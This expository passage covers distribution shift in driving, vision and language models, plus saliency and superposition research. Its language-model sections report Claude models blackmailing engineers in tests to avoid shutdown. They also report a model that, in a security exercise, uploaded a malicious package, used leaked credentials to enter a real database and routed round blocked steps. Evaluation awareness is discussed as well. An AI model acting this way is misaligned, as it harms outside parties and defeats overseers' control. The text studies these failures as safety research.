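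The damage can grow with the square of the journey's length. Suppose that a journey has T steps, and that the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as it is somewhere the human driver would have been. In the worst case, one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and the total is then T − t + 1 mistakes. Adding up over all the steps gives

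expected mistakes ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2.

If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1 mistakes, compared with a worst case of about 5. Doubling the length of the journey doubles the expected number to 0.2 but roughly quadruples the worst case to 20.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use the slightly looser limit T²ε and cite examples in which the cost really does grow this way. Their remedy, called DAgger, collects corrections on the learner's own path:

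1. Train the learner on examples of the expert driving.
2. Let the learner drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add these answers to the training data, train again, and repeat.

With enough rounds and data, the learner's extra cost compared with the expert is at most

u × T × ε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate on the situations collected in training, which now include those caused by the learner's own mistakes, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a single wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

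Ross and colleagues tested imitation learning in a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A kart trained only to copy a human player did not improve with more data, because the extra laps resembled the earlier ones and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the character trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

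The gain was much smaller when the researchers used the method to read handwritten words, with each guessed letter helping to identify the next. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. They point out that only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses, whereas a kart's steering changes everything the camera sees. The size of the problem therefore depends on how far a mistake changes later inputs and how easily the system can recover. Both factors also matter for later arguments that language models' errors must compound as they write.

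On a real road, DAgger also requires letting an imperfect learner drive while someone stands ready to prevent a crash. Human supervision of this kind failed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was distracted.

### From a fooled classifier to a fooled car

An attacker can also create unfamiliar conditions. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, researchers put stickers on a stop sign that made a classifier label it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They had built the classifiers themselves and cropped each picture to the sign by hand. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that the stickers did not fool standard detectors, and argued that the cropping had removed most of the effects of distance and angle. The original team replied that an improved attack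 could fool a detector.

Road tests gave mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues later tested three published attacks on four popular car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They built each attack on two different substitute networks and tested it on stop signs, speed-limit signs or both, depending on what the car could read. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, both on the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer from one recognition model to another.

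Wang and colleagues attribute some of this to memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past its position, even when the researchers had hidden it for a minute. Stickers meant to hide a stop sign must then succeed at every moment when the car might read it. If there are ten such moments and the stickers work 90% of the time, independently at each one, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

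0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

Memory makes fake signs more effective, because the car has to detect the sign only once to remember it. A fake sign that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of registering at least once in ten independent tries.

Memory cannot explain the whole pattern, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The tests were also run in easy conditions, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each combination was run only three times, and the tests measured what the car displayed to its driver, not how it drove. Still, they show that an average can hide a serious weakness, since the 6.67% average understates the risk to the vulnerable car.

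### Noticing, limiting and watching

Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to detect when they were performing badly in new conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues tested networks for a version of this ability. They marked the parts of each picture that annotators could label only with help from the surrounding video or a clear-weather photograph of the same place. Networks gained points for low confidence in those parts and lost points for low confidence elsewhere.

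The obvious confidence signal, the probability that the network gave to its chosen label, lowered the score. DeepLabv3+ scored 70.0 when the researchers treated it as certain about everything and 67.8 when they used its own probabilities. Perfect knowledge of the unclear parts would have raised the score to 73.3. A network designed to detect such parts also scored lower with its own confidence estimates (52.0) than without them (53.0).

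Detecting an unfamiliar input is also of little use without a safe response. Uber's software labeled the woman in Tempe an unknown object several times, but it treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

Developers can avoid some unfamiliar conditions by restricting where and when a car may drive, which engineers call its operational design domain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves this domain. CBS News reported that until November 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose. The state also allows the technology in stages, with separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver and six had permits to test without one.

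Limits on where a vehicle can drive can also create difficult situations. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in April 2024, seven Waymo taxis returning to their depot in San Francisco met a road closure. The only way around was by freeway, which they could not use without a human driver, so they stopped and blocked traffic for up to half an hour. This was far less dangerous than guessing wrongly at speed. Such limits also need a boundary that someone can check, such as a map of approved roads. That boundary is harder to define for a chatbot, because its users can bring up any subject.

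### Waymo's record

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

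Those are Waymo's own comparisons, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety got a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute read individual crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

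The comparison favours Waymo in some ways. Its cars often drive empty (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so a collision has fewer people to injure. The cars also did no driverless freeway driving during the study, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on interstates and freeways. Differences in reporting count against Waymo, since IIHS believes that companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash. Still, a large reduction in crashes on city streets seems well established.

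Waymo's cars did less well on freeways, where they began taking passengers in California in November 2025 after years of testing. In 2026 Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs or into closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It paused freeway service in May and gradually resumed it from late July. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

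On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

The ban is consistent with the crash figures because a crash rate averages over all the miles driven, and closed construction zones make up very few of them. Cars could regularly enter such zones with workers present and still have an excellent average until someone died. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* recounts that floods, a citywide blackout and stopped school buses have also caused Waymo trouble. The freeway problem is more worrying because Waymo had known that construction zones were a problem since at least May, and its corrections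 did not stop the incidents.

### Better perception, or better engineering around it?

Neither crash comparison can show how much better perception contributes to safety, because both compare a complete service, with its sensors, chosen roads and remote staff, to ordinary drivers. Some of the advantage also comes from human impairment. IIHS's president pointed out that human drivers can be drunk, sleepy or distracted, and software with quite ordinary vision would avoid crashes with those causes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the older miles may have been driven by a rather different system from the one now on the road.

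Training on labelled pictures of bad weather more than doubled HRNet's score, so perception can improve a great deal once developers know which conditions to collect. In the Tempe crash, the sensors had detected the woman in time, and the errors came from how the software used that information. To measure directly how much perception contributes compared with operating limits and remote help, a company would have to run the same perception software with and without those safeguards, which it could hardly do safely with passengers.

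The freeway ban comes closest to such a test. After Waymo widened its operating limits, cars with an excellent record on city streets repeatedly drove into places that were closed to traffic. This suggests that much of the safety record comes from the choice of roads, though it doesn't show whether the cars failed to see the closures or saw them and responded wrongly.

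## Does distribution shift mean the same thing for a language model?

When researchers trained a vision network only on images of clear days and then tested it on snowy streets, they knew the conditions were new to it. Researchers can't be as sure that a test is new to a language model trained on much of the internet. Image researchers faced this problem first, when they began training on pictures collected from the web.

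### Accuracy on old and new pictures

Until then, the effect of a shift had often been surprisingly regular. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used more than 3,000 trained models and tested them on pictures like those they had trained on and on pictures from a different source. For ImageNet classifiers, the new pictures came from ImageNet-V2, which other researchers had built by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. The models did worse on the new pictures, but by a predictable amount:

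Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new pictures) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on old pictures) + b.

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve, as in the formula for image certificates, and a and b are fixed for each pair of test sets. If a were 1 and b were −0.5, a model that scored 90% on the old pictures would score about 78% on the new ones, and one that scored 95% would score about 87%. Across 219 ImageNet models, the fitted line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Changing a model's design, training it longer or adding more pictures of the same kind changed its scores on both test sets, but the scores stayed close to such a line.

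The pattern did not hold for microscope slides of breast tissue. Models that were right 95% of the time at the hospitals they had trained on scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at a new hospital. It had also failed for the driving networks, where the one that did better in clear weather did worse in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A test score can therefore predict performance very well under one shift and be nearly useless under another.

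### What CLIP had already seen

A model has effective robustness if it does better on new pictures than the line predicts. According to *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), earlier tests of several hundred models found that changing the design, the training algorithm or the amount of data rarely produced effective robustness, though changing what the data contained sometimes did.

The outstanding case was CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It learned to match pictures from the web to their captions, and it recognised objects in sketches and paintings far better than earlier classifiers trained on ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the captions, the training method and the number of pictures as the main reasons for this robustness, leaving the choice of training data. *Distributionally Robust Classification on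 a Data Budget* (2023) found that when the quantity and variety of data were equal, accurate models trained with captions were less robust than accurate conventional classifiers.

A model trained on varied data may recognize drawings of dogs because it learned features that work in drawings as well as photographs, or because its training data included drawings of dogs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested the second explanation by removing the training pictures most similar to the test pictures, and CLIP kept most of its advantage.

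*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, a follow-up by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), showed why that test was too weak. Removing close copies of the test drawings had left at least 12 million other drawings, paintings and similar images in a collection of 187 million. When the researchers filtered out such images and trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs, it did noticeably worse on drawings.

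Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on web data creates only an illusion of robustness to new conditions. This doesn't matter to someone who just wants a model to recognise drawings, since a model trained on drawings can do that, but it does matter to anyone who uses the model's score to predict how it will perform in conditions the training data did not cover.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures designed to be unfamiliar even to a model trained on the web. Older tests had used blur and noise, which are common in web pictures, so the researchers invented six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles that are themselves other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory, which counts against the idea that robustness comes only from having seen the test conditions before.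 However, only the distortions were new, and the pictures still showed ordinary objects such as dogs, boats and chairs.

### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

Pretraining text covers nearly every subject people write about, so few subjects are new to a language model. But developers teach a model how to behave in later training, which covers far fewer situations. A situation that is common in the pretraining text may therefore never appear in this later training.

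*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this at Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. The scenarios gave the models tools and a goal to pursue on their own, but nearly all of their training on harmless behaviour had used conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the models fell back on patterns from pretraining, including science fiction about misbehaving AIs, where this training gave too little guidance. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

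Fog makes an image classifier worse at recognising things, but the Claude models lost none of their abilities in the unfamiliar setting and were still capable enough to blackmail someone.

### Competence at the wrong task

Image researchers mostly expected a model to become incompetent in new conditions, but alignment researchers came to worry more about a model that stays competent and pursues the wrong goal. They had discussed this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, since at least 2016, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They argued that it might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

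Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Nothing was wrong with the reward, which the agent could earn only by getting the coin, but in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

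Three other games gave similar results:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem (89% of the time) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

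In CoinRun, the agent might have learned to run right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It kept running right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

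The share of coins collected would have been a poor measure of whether the agent was pursuing the coin. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it by accident, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

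More varied training fixed much of the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. DeepMind's *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. The maze agent needed more variety, and relied on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training. In both games, the researchers knew which misleading cue to vary. With chest drains, radiologists knew this only after one of them had noticed the pattern.

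It is fair to ask whether these agents had goals at all. Langosco and colleagues proposed a test that compares two explanations of an agent's path through a game:

goal misgeneralisation = low reward, and p_agent(path) > p_device(path).

p_agent is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards, and p_device is the probability of the path if the system is following a fixed program, averaged over possible programs. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for a system that had memorised a route and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems, so nobody can apply it to a chatbot.

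The experiments do not show that an agent planned, deceived anyone or contained an explicit representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, in which a model learns a search process with an objective of its own. They also acknowledge that the behaviour resembles shortcuts in image classifiers. Running right earned the coin in every training level, just as a metal token could predict pneumonia. Running right was not reward hacking, because it earned little reward once the coin had moved.

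### Can a model recognise a test?

A language model may also respond to signs that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in six models. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each model's internal activations to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. At the best layer, the probe's AUC was above 0.7 for every model, where guessing would give 0.5.

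As with the network that could identify a hospital from an X-ray, this does not show that the models use the information. If a model does use it, a safety test measures only how the model behaves when it recognises a test, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

Researchers can check whether evaluation awareness affects a model's behaviour by changing the activations associated with it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes such work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. These checks may become more important, because earlier research suggests that evaluation awareness increases with model size.

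### When Claude took the internet for a simulation

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies checking new packages. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a real company's database.

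There was plenty of evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the session without its context, the copies classified 79% of the outputs as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions, treated it as part of a simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in 27%.

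Those figures somewhat overstate the model's bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself, after reading in its instructions that there was no internet access.

In a further experiment, Anthropic replayed the session from just before the model settled on the upload and added signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time either way. An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original upload plan, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

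A mistaken view of its surroundings therefore does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic tested newer models alongside Mythos 5 in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. The problem is hard to test for because a developer cannot let a model attack real companies to find out whether it would, whereas an image researcher can test a classifier on real photographs of snow.

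### Training that spreads and training that doesn't

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves in situations the training examples never covered. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models trained to write insecure code could start giving harmful advice and behaving deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of misalignment differed greatly between the questions used to test for it. A model's activations on a question before the harmful training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, so the result depended partly on what the model had already learned. The training also changed activations in similar ways on the training examples and the test questions, which may be how the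 misalignment spreads.

Developers want good behaviour to spread as easily as bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues further trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
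| Examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explained the model's values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least similar to the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet they worked as well as a set of text 28 times their size that closely resembled the tests, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Answer quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

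Training on material similar to a test can also make the test less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. It still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training examples, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

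Earlier training can affect what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how the models should behave. Models trained on different documents could then learn different values from identical further training. In one experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on text about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

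Such successes have not solved the general problem. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The results are better for failures that researchers can already measure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

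Part of the reason bad behaviour seems to spread naturally while good behaviour does not may be that researchers judge the two differently. They need only a few harmful answers on unrelated subjects to conclude that harmful training has spread, but they count training for good behaviour as a success only if the model behaves well almost everywhere. If a training method changed behaviour on half of all subjects, they would consider the effect alarmingly broad if the training was harmful, but disappointingly narrow if it was meant to produce good behaviour.

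### Do errors compound with each word?

In the driving research, a small steering error could take a car somewhere unfamiliar, where it made more errors. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, has made a similar argument against language models. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then, according to a slide quoted by PPC Land, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

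P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time.

According to the slide, this assumes independent errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but points out that the argument also assumes no error can be repaired.

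Both assumptions make a large difference. Suppose the model still gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, but all the errors occur in one task out of ten, where it gets 10% wrong. The other nine tasks contain no errors, so at least 90% of tasks succeed, however long they are.

Now suppose that errors are independent but the model notices and repairs nine out of ten. The rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to

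0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

Repairing errors at a fixed rate only postpones the decline, since the model would again succeed at 37% of tasks with 1,000 steps. To handle much longer tasks, a model has to make fewer errors or repair more of them. Success depends much less on the number of words than on the number of errors left unrepaired, just as the damage in imitation driving depended on how quickly the car could recover.

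Current results do not fit a simple version of LeCun's argument. Language models have written long mathematical proofs that passed proof-checking software, which would have rejected them for any remaining error. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, ran it and kept improving it. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Agents can test their work and try again, so one wrong step does not have to ruin everything after it.

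The Mythos 5 incident is another, unwelcome example of recovery. The session lasted 1,881 actions. If each action had a 1% chance of ending the attempt for good, the chance of getting that far would be about one in 160 million. The model failed to get a phone number it needed to register an email address, then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It never completed the exercise, so the session is evidence only that it could recover from failed steps.

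The same session shows that errors are not independent. Anthropic replayed parts of it with a reminder to stay within the scope of the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came right before its turn, but 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. The researchers call this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

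Some errors are therefore much easier to correct than others. When PyPI blocked an email provider, the model's plan visibly failed, and it could try another. Its assumption that the internet was simulated caused no such failure, so the model could continue for hours without correcting it.

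## What did looking inside image networks pass on?

A correct answer doesn't show how a network reached it, so image researchers also tried to look inside. Some made heatmaps, which colour the pixels that mattered most to a decision. Others studied what individual neurons (the arithmetic units in each layer) respond to and how they work together. Language-model researchers inherited both approaches, along with evidence that an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong.

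### How a heatmap is made

The simplest kind is the gradient map. Let S be the network's score for one label, such as "junco", a small bird. The map gives each pixel value xᵢ the number

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ,

which is how fast the score rises as that value rises. For a linear score such as S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the map is (3, −0.5) for every picture, so the first value matters six times as much as the second. In a deep network the rates differ between pictures, and each map describes only the effect of small changes to one picture.

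Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack uses nearly the same calculation, with the loss in place of the score, to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Raw gradient maps tend to look noisy, and researchers devised alternatives. "Gradient times input" multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation throws away negative values as it works back through the layers. GradCAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

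### The 2018 sanity checks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depended on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output end, and made a new map after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its output should change. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. Those networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than guessing on test pictures, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

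Gradient maps and GradCAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the label no longer matched those in the original map.

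The outline survives because the picture itself is part of the calculation. In a handwritten digit the background pixels are 0, and 0 times any gradient is 0, so the map traces the digit whatever the weights are. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training, produced pictures much like those from the methods that failed. Researchers had often judged heatmaps by eye, so a map that outlined a bird could seem to show a sensible reason for answering "bird".

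These tests can only rule methods out, because a map that changes with the weights can still mislead. They have become a common check. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that some of the methods that failed had done very well on other measures, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to its own new design. Heatmaps are still useful for raising suspicions. In the Covid study, DeGrave and colleagues used them to find cues, then tested those cues by editing the X-rays.

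### Attention maps and written reasoning

Most language models calculate attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. Laid over a sentence, these weights look like a heatmap. A large weight shows that the model drew heavily on a word, but not what it took from the word or whether later layers used it. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that text classifiers could often give almost the same answer with very different attention weights. Other researchers replied that the original weights can still be informative even if alternatives exist. Removing the heavily weighted words and checking whether the answer changes is a more direct test.

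A language model's written reasoning is even more tempting to accept as an explanation, because it is already in plain words. GPT-5's report on a chest X-ray it had never received shows that a fluent account may not be based on the thing it describes. One aim Anthropic lists for its interpretability research is to find cases "where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it's actually doing".

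Written reasoning has an advantage over a heatmap because it can affect the model's answer, since the model reads its earlier tokens as it continues. Researchers can therefore alter a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends reading this reasoning as one of the first things to try. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activations into text. These translations are easy to read, so people may trust them too readily, and they need the kind of checks that heatmaps needed.

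### Curves, wheels and windows

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying networks the way biologists study cells. They had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, mainly in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, and they made three claims that they called speculative:

1. The basic units of a network are features, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons in a layer, and sometimes to a single neuron.
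2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can read as algorithms.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

One of their tools was feature visualisation, in which software starts with a meaningless picture and repeatedly changes its pixels, using gradients, to make a chosen neuron more active. For some neurons in InceptionV1, this reliably produced curves. This is evidence that curves cause those neurons to become active, as well as being correlated with their activity, because the procedure adds only what raises a neuron's activity.

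Olah and colleagues had other evidence besides these pictures. The same neurons responded strongly to photographs containing curves at the right angle, and to drawn curves, but not to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a picture, one curve neuron's response weakened and the next in the family became active. The weights also fit this explanation, since each neuron received positive input from simpler curve detectors lying along the curve and negative input from those at opposing angles, and later neurons for circles and spirals used its output. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand, following their understanding of the algorithm. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, which would be unlikely if the researchers had seriously misunderstood the circuit.

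A neuron in a later layer detected cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) objected that this account leaves out all the other connections into the car neuron, and that it doesn't explain how the network detects wheels in the layer before. Even for curves, Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

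Their evidence for the third claim was thin, and they called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and one other simple feature in several network designs, but they had not shown that complex features, or the circuits that produce them, also recur across designs.

### Neurons with several meanings

In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah proposed reverse-engineering a network by first understanding all the neurons, then the weights that connect them. InceptionV1 already contained an obstacle to this plan, a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation showed nothing that these had in common. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

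The car circuit suggested why such neurons form. InceptionV1 had a neuron dedicated to cars, but the next layer spread information about cars over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can usually tell them apart, and sharing neurons leaves others free for other uses. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

For a while, single neurons still looked promising. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) described a neuron in CLIP that responded both to pictures of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". Most neurons in the layer they studied seemed interpretable. But a model that treats a thing and its name alike is easy to fool with writing, and the attacker doesn't need to compute gradients. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave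 "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported that a handwritten note was enough to make CLIP label an apple an iPod.

Language models have some neurons of this kind. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that when researchers fed images into a model trained only on text, some of its neurons responded to particular visual features and made related words more likely. But according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

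### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. Suppose that a network has to store three features, each present (1) or absent (0), using only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, spaced 120 degrees apart like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

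The network stores the features by adding up the directions of those that are present. It reads feature i by multiplying the stored pair by wᵢ, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the two results. It then replaces any negative reading with zero.

| Features present | Stored pair | Raw readings | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
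| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme is perfect when one feature is present and fails when several are. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least two coincide in

1 − 0.95³ − 3 × 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.7%

of cases. A network that stored two features exactly and dropped the third would be wrong 5% of the time, so superposition is the better bargain as long as features are rare.

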